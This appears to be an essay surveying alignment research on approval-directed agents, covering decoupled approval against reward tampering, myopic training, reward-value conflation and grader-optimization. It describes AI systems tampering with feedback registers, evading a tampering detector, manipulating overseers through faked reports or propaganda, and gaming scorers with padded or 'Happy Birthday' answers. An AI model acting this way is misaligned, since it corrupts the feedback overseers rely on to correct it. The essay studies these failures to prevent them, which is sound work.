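Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how well a machine could predict an overseer's judgement. That judgement also depends on when she gives it. The delivery company's overseer can rate a plan as soon as she has read it, or wait a month and count the parcels that arrived on time. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld worked out how this timing affects the agent's choices.

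### What the overseer sees before she scores

Oesterheld's model covers a single decision. The agent takes an action A, which affects part of H, the history of the world's states. The overseer sees the action, makes an observation O of the world and gives a reward R. She knows everything the agent knows and may also have information, Eᵣ, about how to calculate the reward, perhaps because she cannot express some of her values in a form the agent's algorithm can use.

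She could reward some actions whatever their results, for example by giving 0 to any plan that changes the delivery log. Oesterheld sets this possibility aside because designers usually care about results, such as whether a car arrives on time or hurts somebody. His overseer has a utility function U over states of the world, and her reward is her estimate of U(H). For an action a, an observation o and further information eᵣ, the reward is

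r = E[U(H) | eᵣ, a, o]

where the bar means "given". Usually both a and o tell her something about H, but the model is easiest to understand at two extremes. In the observed-outcome case,

E[U(H) | eᵣ, a, o] = E[U(H) | eᵣ, o]

Once she has seen o, knowing which action the agent took doesn't change her estimate. If she has counted the parcels that reached customers on time, she doesn't need to know which plan produced the count. In the action-only case,

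E[U(H) | eᵣ, a, o] = E[U(H) | eᵣ, a]

and o adds nothing to what the action has already told her. She has read the plan and has to forecast the rest.

If the overseer will score results, the agent therefore does best by predicting what will happen, but if she will score the plan, it does best by predicting what she expects to happen. An agent that foresees the opaque schedule's gains will choose that schedule if she is going to count parcels and avoid it if she is going to read the plan. An overseer who waits for results has in effect brought back outcome-scored search, with her own utility function as the score.

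The observed-outcome equation also assumes that the observation is trustworthy. Suppose she sees only the drivers' log, and the planner has changed how drivers fill it in. If she knew the plan, she could tell that the 15-point rise means nothing. Oesterheld's overseer, an ideal reasoner, would disregard the rise, but a busy manager who looks only at the monthly figure would give the logging change her highest score.

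### Whose reasoning governs the choice

Oesterheld was mainly interested in decision theory, and he used Newcomb's problem to separate the agent's reasoning from the overseer's. In this problem, a player can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the player would take only that box, and has left it empty if it predicted that the player would take both. The player's choice can no longer affect what is in the boxes.

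Evidential decision theorists judge an action by the outcome they would expect if they learned they had taken it. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and taking both has an expected value of 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000, so they take one. Causal decision theorists count only what the action causes. Taking both boxes adds $1,000 whether or not the million is there, so they take both. Philosophers have argued about this for decades, and *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) still reports no consensus.

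An approval-directed agent can face the question twice: the agent has to work out which action will earn the most reward, and the overseer has to work out how much utility an action is worth. Oesterheld considers one version of the problem in which she eventually sees the money, and another in which the money goes towards her goals out of her sight, so that she knows only how many boxes the agent took. He proves the following results:

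| Agent reasons | Overseer reasons | Boxes taken if she sees the money | Boxes taken if she sees only the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causally | Causally | Both | Both |
| Causally | Evidentially | Both | One |
| Evidentially | Causally | One | Both |
| Evidentially | Evidentially | One | One |

When the overseer sees the money, she just counts it, so the agent's choice depends on its own way of reasoning. When she sees only the choice, it depends on how she reasons. Suppose she gives a reward equal to the number of dollars she expects the agent to get. If she reasons evidentially, she gives 900,000 for one box and 101,000 for both. Even a causal agent then takes one box, because doing so causes the larger reward. If she reasons causally and thinks the opaque box is as likely to be full as empty, she gives 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both, and even an evidential agent takes both.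 Any further information she has doesn't change these results because, as in Christiano's diamond example, the agent can't expect it to push her estimate in a particular direction.

Once the agent has taken both boxes, a causal overseer agrees with evidential overseers that the opaque one is probably empty, so her most accurate estimate is 101,000. But an agent that expects to be rewarded according to her most accurate estimates will take one box, which she considers a mistake. To get it to take both boxes, she has to base the reward on a figure she doesn't believe.

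Christiano claimed in 2014, without proof, that designers could leave the choice of decision theory to the overseer. Oesterheld's result supports him if the overseer scores the action before seeing any of what followed. Scoring this early makes the reward less accurate and may slow the agent's learning. If the overseer bases the score on both the action and later observations, designers have to make sure that the overseer and the agent follow the same decision theory.

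Christiano never defined approval-directed agency formally, but he seems to have always wanted the overseer to judge the action alone. Oesterheld cites an online comment in which Christiano apparently treated it as crucial that the overseer not observe the action's consequences. Even then, the score depends on expected outcomes, because Oesterheld's overseer estimates U(H) whether or not it observes the consequences, using a forecast when it doesn't.

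The proofs assume an agent that already has a model of the world and is known to reason in one of the two ways. Oesterheld left open which decision theory, if any, describes actual reinforcement learning systems. Bell and colleagues partly answered this in 2021. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) summarises their work as showing that systems that learn a value for each action can only converge to "ratifiable" policies, roughly those that still look best when the environment has adapted to them. Always taking one box isn't ratifiable, because if the predictor expects the player to do so, the million is there and the player could gain another $1,000 by taking both.

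### Asking about one action while taking another

An overseer who judges only the action still has to get her rating to the agent, and the action may interfere with that rating. In his Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah gives the example of a personal assistant that occasionally asks its user how satisfied she is, writes the answer to a file and trains on the file. If the assistant overwrites the file with perfect scores, ordinary training reinforces the overwriting. The user might object, but the assistant would still train on the perfect scores.

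A DeepMind team looked for a way round this. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, first considered having a person score a description of every action before the system carries it out. The rating would then arrive before the action could corrupt it, but someone would have to answer at every step. Their alternative, decoupled approval, lets the system act without waiting. Each step goes like this:

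1. The system's policy, its rule for choosing actions, draws an action at random according to its current probabilities, and the system carries it out.
2. The same policy independently draws another action, the query.
3. The overseer rates the query as something to do in the situation the system was in before it acted.
4. Training makes the query more or less likely in future, according to the rating that arrives.

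Christiano's learning scheme already allowed Hugh to rate actions that Arthur hadn't taken. Uesato and colleagues specified how to choose those actions and proved the consequences of choosing them that way. They set the discount factor γ to 0 because the overseer's rating is meant to cover an action's long-term effects.

A toy problem in the paper's appendix shows why it helps to draw the queried action separately from the action taken. The desired action deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating, whichever action that rating is for. If the system always asks about the action it has just taken, it receives 1 for the desired action and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. If it instead draws the query separately and tampers on half its steps, tampering adds an average of 5 to the ratings of both actions. The ratings then average 6 for the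 desired action and 5 for tampering, so the desired action keeps its true lead of 1.

The proof for policy-gradient training, which adjusts the policy's probabilities directly, generalizes this. If k is the query, δ(s, k) its true rating and c the corruption, training changes the policy in proportion to

(δ(s, k) + c) × ∇ log π(k | s)

where the last factor is the direction that makes k more likely. The action taken determines c, and the system draws k independently of that action, so the corruption contributes E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)] on average. The second factor is zero, because a policy's probabilities always add up to 1 and it can't make every action more likely at once. The expected change is therefore the same as it would be with honest ratings.

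Q-learning, which estimates the feedback for each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate, needs an extra correction. Suppose the system in the toy problem tampers on 90% of steps for half its training and on 10% for the other half. Suppose also that its queries about tampering fall mostly in the half when it tampers most. Those queries then receive an average bonus of 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2, while queries about the desired action receive only 1.8. The resulting estimates are 8.2 for tampering and 2.8 for the desired action, even though the system made independent draws at every step.

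Uesato and colleagues correct for this by making larger updates for queries that the policy rarely makes. The corrected method favoured the desired action more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs on the toy problem. The method without the correction did so in 15 runs, and the method without decoupling did so in none.

### Apples, doors and movable ratings

The main experiments used REALab, a simulated 3D world in which the system receives feedback as a number encoded by the distance between two blocks, called a register. Pushing or throwing a block changes that number. In the main task, the system controls a character that collects small apples worth 1 point each and can open a door to a large apple worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best strategy is to collect the small ones first.

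All the approval ratings came from a neural network, not a human. The network had learned the task with rewards it couldn't alter, so its ratings were in effect forecasts of future apples. This simulated overseer neither rewarded nor penalised tampering. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
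|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Rewards the system can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

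The 6% in the last row is a baseline for accidental bumps, since that system had no incentive to move the blocks. Decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate.

Most of the improvement came before decoupling, when the researchers replaced long-horizon reward with one-step approval. Systems trained on approval of the action taken did not seek out registers. They collected apples as intended until they came across a register, tampered with it to raise their feedback, and went back to the apples. The comparison changes both the horizon and the kind of feedback, so it doesn't show how much each contributed, but the behaviour is consistent with a system that has no reason to set up later opportunities.

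That might suggest that a short horizon is enough if registers are rarely on the way to the apples. Uesato and colleagues thought real systems would also need decoupling, because people would probably rate larger actions, such as an instruction to a lower-level controller, and one such action can set off a long sequence that includes tampering. Christiano had hoped to keep actions too small to contain a whole attack, but this is harder if people also need actions large enough to judge.

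In an earlier test on a separate system that tampered, the detector caught every episode of tampering. But a system trained against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, nudging each a little at a time, and tampered without triggering the detector in 46% of episodes. Shah considered it a strength that decoupled approval does not depend on recognising tampering. The user only has to notice that overwriting the satisfaction file doesn't help with being a good assistant, even if she doesn't realise that it would corrupt her feedback.

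In a second task, the simulated overseer did penalise tampering. The approval-trained systems tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling, compared with 68% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Decoupling made a visible difference only when the overseer was indifferent to tampering.

### Actions that raise their own ratings

The proofs assume that corruption adds the same amount to the rating of every possible query. Uesato and colleagues said this assumption was too strong for many real settings. It fails for "self-aggrandizing" actions, which raise the ratings of queries about themselves in particular. Christiano's mind-hacking example is one such action, because a hacked Hugh approves of hacking.

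Suppose Hugh recovers after every step and the system hacks him on a fraction p of steps. Under decoupled approval, the average ratings equal the ones Arthur expected in that example. Doing nothing has the higher average rating when p is below 4/9, or about 44%, so training makes hacking rarer if it starts below that level and more common if it starts above. Uesato and colleagues suspected that something like their guarantee would still hold if self-aggrandizing actions were rare enough at each step, but left the proof to later work.

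Hugh's recovery is a generous assumption too. Shah pointed out that REALab undoes any tampering at the end of each episode. Decoupled approval only avoids reinforcing a tampering action after the system has tried it, so the system may still try one at random. That may be good enough if each act does a little harm, but not if a single act permanently rewrites the code that calculates the reward. Shah thought the method might do better with future systems that reason about their incentives before acting, since they might never try tampering.

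The overseer's job also gets harder, because she has to rate actions that nobody carries out, without seeing where they would have led. The theory assumes that she rates them correctly. The experiments avoided this difficulty by using a simulated overseer that could already do the task.

Decoupled approval has since served more as a precursor than as a working method. Farquhar and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it resembled their approach, since both steer a system's long-term influence by something other than its future reward, but "with stronger assumptions and more conceptual implementations". When they tried a related scheme, which scored an action by letting a frozen model finish the task, reward hacking returned. Their own method keeps the one-step horizon but rates the action the system actually takes, so the system still has an incentive to manipulate whoever rates that step.

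## 2020: Whether approval feedback is outcome feedback in another form

Christiano's learning scheme and decoupled approval both train each action only on the rating for that action, with no credit from later steps. This is called myopic training, and it amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with the discount factor γ set to 0. In 2020 Richard Ngo argued that this restriction makes training much harder and that nobody had shown it to have a clear safety benefit. Rohin Shah defended myopic training, and by the end of their exchange they had narrowed the disagreement to whether an overseer can approve an action for any reason other than its likely results.

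### The cost of rating actions early

An ordinary reinforcement learner only needs an overseer who can recognise a good result. If it sends an email, the overseer can give a reward of 0, wait for the reply and then reward or penalise the learner, and the algorithm works out how much credit the email deserves. A myopic learner gets its only feedback on the email straight away, so the overseer has to predict the reply. Ngo also gave the example of AlphaGo, whose designers only had to write a rule for who had won. If they had trained it on approval, they would have had to understand the advantages of each move before the program could learn to play it. He thought this would have set the work back by years or decades.

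Shah agreed that this would be a serious handicap if people could specify the right reward. But someone has to predict long-term effects in any case, since nobody can wait a century to score one action. Ngo had acknowledged that feedback on plans lasting decades would need foresight. Shah preferred to have the overseer make these predictions, perhaps with the system's help, because he didn't trust the system to choose actions based on what people consider good.

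### Turning approval into reward

Ngo's central argument is mathematical. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward from taking action a in state s and then making the best possible choices. If the action leads to state s′,

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Now let M(s, a) be the overseer's approval of action a in state s. Putting M in place of Q and solving for the reward gives

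R(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ × max M(s′, a′)

A long-horizon learner with this reward has M as its Q. In every state its best action is the one with the highest approval, which is also the action a myopic learner would choose. Here are two actions with γ at 0.9:

| | First action | Second action |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 6 | 8 |
| Highest approval available in the next state | 5 | 9 |
| Equivalent reward | 6 − 0.9 × 5 = 1.5 | 8 − 0.9 × 9 = −0.1 |
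| Best total from here | 1.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 6 | −0.1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8 |

The first action has the higher immediate reward, but the totals are again 6 and 8. As long as the learner keeps choosing well, the amount the formula subtracts at one step is added back at the next, so only the first approval is left. The best totals from the next states are 5 and 9 for the same reason. The learner gains nothing extra by heading for states where it can earn high approval, because the reward for reaching them is lower by exactly the approval it can earn there.

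So if some set of approvals favours a policy, whether dangerous or safe, some ordinary reward function favours it too. Ngo concluded that a short horizon makes no inherent difference to what training favours.

That conclusion is about optimal policies, meaning what a learner would do after unlimited training, and doesn't show that the two methods learn equally well. Ngo granted that myopic training would outperform the converted version, because a long-horizon learner has to work out again how much credit each action deserves, even though the approvals already specified this. Shah asked why anyone with good approvals would convert them.

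The equivalence also assumes that the system can't influence its own training. If it can raise the feedback at certain steps, a long-horizon learner will seek out those steps, while a myopic one won't. DeepMind's experiments with movable registers illustrate this difference. Ngo doubted that it mattered much in practice. He thought that, with basic precautions, a system would hardly ever find a way to alter its training code by accident, so one that did alter it would already have intended to. He thought designers should prevent that intention from forming, and he didn't expect myopic training to help with that.

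The equivalence also doesn't show that a system trained on approval has preferences about the state of the world. Alex Turner, who was more sympathetic to approval then than in 2022, pointed out that even a system that picks actions at random maximizes some reward function, and nobody expects it to seek power. The reward in Ngo's formula can also depend on the action itself, so it can't always be rewritten as a reward for reaching certain states. Whether approval leads to power-seeking depends on how the overseer decides what to approve.

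### Berries and boats

Ngo imagined a system that gets points for collecting berries. It has the usual instrumental subgoals, because more resources mean more berries. Ngo then replaced the points with an overseer who approves of actions to the extent that she expects them to lead to more berries. If her forecasts are right, she also approves of gathering resources, so the system has the same subgoals as before. Many approval rules, such as approving only of standing still, don't have this effect, but they don't train a system to do anything useful.

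Shah answered that an overseer who saw the system trying to take over the world to get more berries would disapprove, and the system would stop. Ngo replied that a reward function can also penalise unauthorised power-seeking, if its author is equally able to notice such behaviour. They disagreed about that condition. Shah's main argument for myopic training was that small errors in a reward function can lead to high reward for catastrophic behaviour, while small errors in approval are unlikely to lead to approval of it.

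Shah gave the example of a boat-racing game. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes how the designers wanted fast laps and rewarded the boat for hitting targets along the course, but it learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing the lap. Shah said a person approving individual actions would never have approved of the circling. He accepted that a person giving rewards by hand would probably have prevented it too, and took this to show that people are better at judging actions than at writing reward functions. This is a better argument for having a person watch than for a short horizon.

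A short horizon can limit the effect of a scoring mistake. Suppose a mistake adds 1 to the score of a useless step that the system can repeat forever. Under myopic training, the mistake changes the system's choice only if the useless step was already within 1 point of the best one. A long-horizon learner adds up the discounted errors from every repetition, which total 10 points with γ at 0.9 (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ...) and 100 with γ at 0.99. Ngo objected that a small error can lie in the process that produces the approvals. Such an error can have large effects, because an overseer with one wrong belief may misjudge thousands of actions.

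They also disagreed about how people judge actions. Ngo held that people think in terms of outcomes by default. He argued that an overseer faced with a novel strategy can only predict its outcome and decide how good that would be, so she might as well wait and observe the outcome. Shah thought people mostly follow habits and rules of thumb. For instance, most people reject killing one patient to save five with his organs, and he doubted that they reach this view by forecasting the results.

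The delivery company's overseer shows that both views can be right about the same person. She rated the rerouting by its expected results, but she could refuse to falsify a log whatever the consequences. Ngo's challenge was to find standards that don't depend on results for work that people don't understand. An overseer might reward good steps of reasoning without considering what they lead to, but Ngo thought this would be very hard.

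Shah's answer was to make the overseer more capable than the system. In iterated amplification, a person uses many copies of the current system to help judge the next one. In debate, two systems argue against each other before a judge, and the judge together with one debater can oversee the other. Such an overseer would be too slow to do the work herself, but she could train a fast system that surpassed any unaided human without surpassing her. Shah conceded that an overseer training a system smarter than herself would probably have to focus on consequences. Ngo had also assumed a more capable overseer. He thought the answer depended on what happens during amplification, and neither of them settled the question.

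### Many approvals and one dangerous plan

Turner compared a system rewarded whenever he has a fun day with one that takes the actions he would approve of as likely to lead to a fun adventure. He expected the first to take over the world and not give him a very fun day. The second could take over only through a long series of actions, each approved separately, and those partly independent judgements would have to combine into a dangerous policy. He thought this was possible but wasn't convinced it would happen.

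Ngo denied that the judgements were independent, since in each one the overseer considers whether the action will lead to a fun adventure. As an invented example, suppose a takeover needs ten steps and the overseer has a one in five chance of wrongly approving each. If her mistakes are independent, she approves all ten steps about once in 10 million attempts. If they all come from one false belief, such as that extra resources never do any harm, she approves all ten one time in five.

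Turner also asked why influencing the overseer should lead to power in particular. Ngo returned to the berries example and answered that, to train a competitive system, the overseer has to approve of actions according to how much they help to reach valuable states, and gaining power often helps. This seems right for an overseer who looks only at the forecast. But an overseer who rates every step also sees the situation that earlier steps have produced. By the time the delivery planner requests its fortieth van, there is much more evidence against a belief that seemed harmless when it requested its second.

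### Approving at the end of the episode

To reduce the disadvantage of early ratings, Shah suggested that the overseer could let the system finish an episode, look at everything that happened, and then rate each action separately. The system would still learn about each action only from that action's rating.

Ngo replied that this brings back the manipulation that a short horizon was meant to prevent. For example, the delivery planner could offer in week one to write the overseer's monthly report, quietly change which parcels count as late in week two, and deliver a report of record performance in week three. If she rates the first step when the planner proposes it, she gives it perhaps a 5 for saving her some work, and nothing the planner does later can raise that rating. If she waits until she has read the report, she believes the month went very well and gives all three steps a 9, so training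 makes all three more likely.

γ is 0 throughout this example. The algorithm passes no credit back from week three to week one, but the overseer does it herself. Shah agreed that anyone worried about manipulation over a given number of actions shouldn't let that many go by before rating them. Ngo called the arrangement "semi-myopia" and found it interesting as a compromise, since it makes the overseer's job easier at the price of more exposure to manipulation.

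He also argued that rating each action immediately may not be enough to prevent manipulation. Suppose a system writes novels one paragraph at a time, so that no single paragraph can manipulate anyone. It plans a book that will sell well and also contains propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest, and if she predicts it in enough detail, her forecast will include the propaganda. Reading it sways her slightly, so she rates the opening a little higher, and training reinforces the plan. She can't discard the propaganda from her forecast because, for all she knows, it helps the book sell.

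Ngo argued that if the overseer's forecast is too vague to contain the propaganda, it will also be too vague to judge plans that depend on detail. To approve of making bolts for a rocket, an overseer has to know which ones it will need months before anyone fits them. He thought engineering plans depended more on exact details than persuasion did, so he considered it unlikely that a forecast could be detailed enough for the rocket but too vague to be persuasive.

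The rocket example seems the weaker part of this argument. A manager can approve a bolt because it matches a drawing she has already checked, so she needn't predict that detail. The novel example is harder to answer because the value of the opening depends on text that nobody has written yet. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, offered an exception. If training rewards a system for matching the answer the overseer would have given, she never has to judge the consequences of the system's own answer, and a manipulative paragraph scores well only if she would have written it. Ngo thought the exception was reasonable but didn't expect systems trained this way to keep up with others.

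### Short-sighted training and far-sighted thinking

Myopic training limits the feedback a system receives but doesn't determine how the system thinks. Suppose a grandmaster scores each of a chess program's moves as soon as the program makes it, and the result of the game never changes those scores. The scores still depend on what the grandmaster expects each move to lead to ten moves later, so a program that predicts them well has probably learned to look ahead.

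Ngo argued that if the approvals equal the Q-values for some long-term reward, the myopic learner and the ordinary one both do well by estimating Q, and the same kinds of thinking help both. Shah agreed, and didn't regard short-sighted thinking as a major benefit of the method. Turner realised partway through the discussion that he had been defending a way of thinking while Ngo was criticising a way of training. Christiano's approval-directed agent is a proposal about how a system makes decisions. Ngo objected that people proposed myopic training as the way to get such an agent without explaining why it should produce one.

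Hubinger cared more about how a system thinks. He hoped that a system whose goals concerned only its present output would have no reason to deceive its trainers for a later aim, and he accepted that long-horizon training might produce such a system. He preferred to train a system to imitate its overseer. Ngo asked what would make that system think about how the overseer would pursue a goal instead of simply pursuing it, since both ways of thinking produce the same answers in training. Hubinger replied that an imitator would still differ from a system that pursued the goal, because it would copy even the overseer's odd habits.

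Abram Demski agreed with Ngo that the label "myopic" means little by itself, since a system trained with γ at 0 to copy a long-horizon learner will be about as far-sighted as the original. He couldn't say how to write a useful definition, but he thought it would have to capture Shah's claim about errors, so that training counts as myopic only if small mistakes in the feedback rarely cause large failures. Random mistakes scattered over separate answers would be tolerable under such a definition, but not a mistaken idea about human values that fed into many later answers.

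### When a learner adds up its approvals

The subtraction in Ngo's formula is needed to stop a long-horizon learner from counting future benefits more than once. Suppose that each week the delivery planner can either redraft its routes or put them into use, which ends the project. The overseer rates redrafting 6, because better routes bring better deliveries closer, and rates putting the routes into use 8. A myopic learner puts them into use. A long-horizon learner that treats her ratings as rewards, with γ at 0.9, gets 8 for finishing but 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 60 for redrafting forever. Her rating of each redraft already includes the future benefit of good routes, so the learner counts that benefit again every week. With the subtraction, each redraft earns 6 − 0.9 × 8 = −1.2, and finishing is best again.

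Marklund and colleagues studied this mistake, which they call conflating reward and value. Their example has three states. In the common state, where the reward is 0, the system's attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε at each step and takes it to the instrumental goal, where the reward is −1. From there the system can move to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state, or it can stay and receive −1 at every step. The best policy always moves on, while the worst stays at the instrumental goal and averages −1 per step.

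If M is 20 and ε is 0.01, a full circuit lasts 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Being at the instrumental goal is worth about 18.6 more than being in the common state, because the 20 is only one step away. If the designers' score is nine parts true reward and one part value, the instrumental goal scores 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.6, or about 0.96. A learner scores 0.96 per step by staying there but only about 0.21 per step by completing the circuit, so it stays, and its true reward averages −1 per step.

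The paper's first theorem generalizes this. Write the designers' score, up to a change of scale and a constant, as

(1 − β) × reward + β × value

where β is the degree of conflation. However small β is, as long as it stays above some fixed positive level, every policy that maximizes the average score has a true average of −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough. Two features of the example cause the trouble. The system can't often revisit the state with the high reward, and it can easily remain in a state that is valuable only for where it leads.

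Human feedback can produce this kind of score without anyone intending it. In a common method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and an algorithm finds rewards that would explain their choices. The algorithm assumes that people judge only what happens within each clip, but they also care where it ends. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people count the value of the final state, and the clips are single steps from the same starting point, then with unlimited data the algorithm learns the value function plus a constant. In the three-state example, a learner trained with this as its reward behaves as badly as possible whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is only about 1.01 when ε is 0.01. With longer clips, the algorithm learns a mixture of reward and value.

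The theorems about bad behaviour cover only this toy example, and the paper concedes that its definition of conflation is probably too strict for real systems. But it cites a real case from 2018, when Borja Ibarz and colleagues used a learned reward to train an agent on the video game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to cross a ladder to reach a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. In a more worrying hypothetical case, people want a system to shut down, but the learned score rewards steps towards shutting down, so the system may stay on to keep collecting that reward.

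The designers of Shah's boat rewarded it for hitting targets because a boat hits them on its way round the course, so they too rewarded a means as if it were an end. An overseer might well have approved of hitting the first target. She would have stopped the circling only if she noticed the repetition or used a training method that didn't add up her approvals.

### Scoring an action against the best alternative

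Approvals can also express how an action compares with the best one available. Advantage is the value of an action minus the value of the current state, so the best action has an advantage of 0 and every other action has a negative one. If a state offers only two actions, worth 6 and 8, their advantages are −2 and 0. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that people's comparisons reflect something close to advantage. They prove that a long-horizon learner can use exact advantages as rewards and keep the same optimal policies, because the highest total it can collect from any state is 0, which it gets only by choosing the best action every time.

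Learned estimates of advantage are never exact. If errors make the total for a loop of actions positive, a learner that adds up these estimates without discounting will repeat the loop forever. If every loop has a negative total, the learner will head for an ending even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues compared this learner with one that takes the action with the highest estimated advantage at each step. The two performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs on small grid worlds, and in 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better.

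Knox and colleagues recommend the one-step rule when people's preferences reflect advantage. It is simpler, it needs no further training, and adding a constant to every score doesn't affect it. They observe that developers of chat models such as ChatGPT had in effect already adopted it by treating each reply as a separate task, with γ set to 0. This choice is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, because conversations have many turns, but it is correct if they are advantages. The 2025 experiments by Farquhar and colleagues also pair far-sighted approval with a one-step horizon.

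Training language models to solve mathematics problems has gone wrong without this precaution. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained a scorer on solution steps, each labelled by whether any of eight attempts to continue from it reached the right answer. Its scores were therefore partly forecasts of success. When they rewarded a small model for the sum of these scores as well as for correct answers, it learned to pad its solutions with needless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. Its accuracy on the MATH benchmark fell from 24.9% before training to 11.2%. Training with the reward for correct answers alone raised accuracy to 30.6%.

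One of their remedies, Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's score. This is Ngo's formula with γ set to 1, except that it uses the step the model takes next, not the best available one. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 before the final answer, their rewards become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. The rewards from the second step onwards add up to 0.8, which is that step's own score. In effect, training reinforces each step according to its own approval and whether the final answer is right, and padding brings no extra reward. Accuracy returned to 30.7%.

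Other designers reward the rise from one score to the next. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) trains a scorer to predict, after each word or fragment, the score of the finished answer. The change from one prediction to the next measures what the latest fragment contributed. When an answer listing Fibonacci numbers gives 10 instead of 8, the predicted score drops sharply at the 10. The changes add up to the final score, so length alone adds no reward.

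With a discount factor γ, however, plain differences between progress estimates no longer cancel. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a robotics paper, warns that a robot rewarded for these differences does best by staying in a nearly finished state rather than risking completing the task. The standard correction multiplies the later estimate by γ before subtracting the earlier one. With γ at 0.9, waiting at 90% progress then earns a reward of −0.09 per step instead of zero.

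Adding up scores can also go wrong when the scores measure something other than future success. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) used a scorer trained on human judgements of whether each step was correct. With summed scores, training collapsed by step 25, and the model's average on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 39.5 to about 30. The summed scores had favoured writing out preliminary thoughts over attempting the solution. Judging each solution by its worst remaining step instead raised the average to 49.3. Even then, after about 270 training steps, the model began earning high scores by replying "Happy Birthday" or writing nothing.

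## 2022: Whether a search for approval becomes a search for the overseer's mistakes

A model that earns high scores by writing "Happy Birthday" found its scorer's mistake by chance during training. In two 2022 essays, the first written with Garrett Baker, Alex Turner argued that a planner aiming for high scores would search for such mistakes deliberately. He concluded that designers should abandon every scheme that motivates a system to get high scores from an evaluator.

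### What happens if the training succeeds

Turner supposes that designers want a planner to make diamonds. They build an evaluator that estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce, and they train the planner to propose the plans the evaluator rates highest. If the training works perfectly, the planner's only goal is a high rating. A plan can achieve that goal either because it would produce many diamonds or because the evaluator overestimates how many it would produce.

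The number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length, so a wide enough search will include some that the evaluator gets badly wrong. An honest plan deserves only as high a rating as the diamonds it would produce justify, but a misleading plan's rating has no similar limit. The more capable the planner, the more likely its highest-rated plan is to be misleading. Turner uses the term grader-optimization for planning whose main or only aim is to increase the evaluator's output.

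The planner can exploit an evaluator's mistakes without tampering with anything. Turner's evaluation can be purely hypothetical, such as the rating Albert Einstein would give a plan if he thought about it for a while. Nobody can bribe or threaten Einstein now, but his rating still depends on what the plan contains, so the planner can search for a plan that would confuse him. In a more demanding example, a team of enhanced humans spends 5,000 years estimating how many diamonds a plan would yield. Turner expects that some sequence of commands would impair everyone who studied it, causing them to stop early and write down an enormous number.

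Wei Dai, a commenter, said that he would spend the first 4,999 years improving himself and his AI helpers, and would return an error message if he still felt unsure. Turner replied that anything less than a perfectly robust procedure would get hacked. Dai's rule reduces the danger because a team that returns an error never reads the plan, but the team must judge correctly when it is ready to read it.

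Turner thinks choosing a simpler goal doesn't help either. He expects a superintelligent planner to exploit an evaluator of flower-planting or dog-petting just as it would exploit an evaluator of human welfare, and he takes this as a sign that the design is at fault. A reader objected that some evaluators are impossible to fool, such as one that gives a 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing gum in an exactly specified way and a 0 to everything else. Turner accepted this and narrowed his claim to plans that the designers couldn't have specified themselves, though the narrower claim still covers most of what people would want a powerful planner for.

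### Evaluation-child and value-child

Turner illustrates the alternative with a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. In one version, she makes the son ("evaluation-child") care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. In the other, she makes him ("value-child") care about working hard and behaving well.

Evaluation-child and value-child behave alike at first. Then evaluation-child learns more about how his mother judges plans. She has a crush on his gym teacher, so his mental model of her slightly overrates plans that keep him near the gym, and he starts to prefer those plans. When he is much cleverer, he works out her judgement as a procedure and looks for its weak points. He might find that drawing strange scribbles on a blackboard while tilting his head to the left makes the model return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. Value-child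 has no reason to look for such a plan, because he cares about working hard, and scribbling on a blackboard isn't hard work.

Value-child can still make mistakes. One commenter imagined him reading popular neuroscience, deciding that brain surgery would make him more diligent, and asking a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen. But he argued that value-child has a reason to guard against plans that fool him, since they get him less of what he wants, while evaluation-child gets exactly what he wants from a plan that fools his mother.

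Someone can rate plans without being a grader-optimizer. When Turner thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds most fun, he is using the ratings to have a fun day. He would be a grader-optimizer only if his goal in life were to find the plan he would rate most fun.

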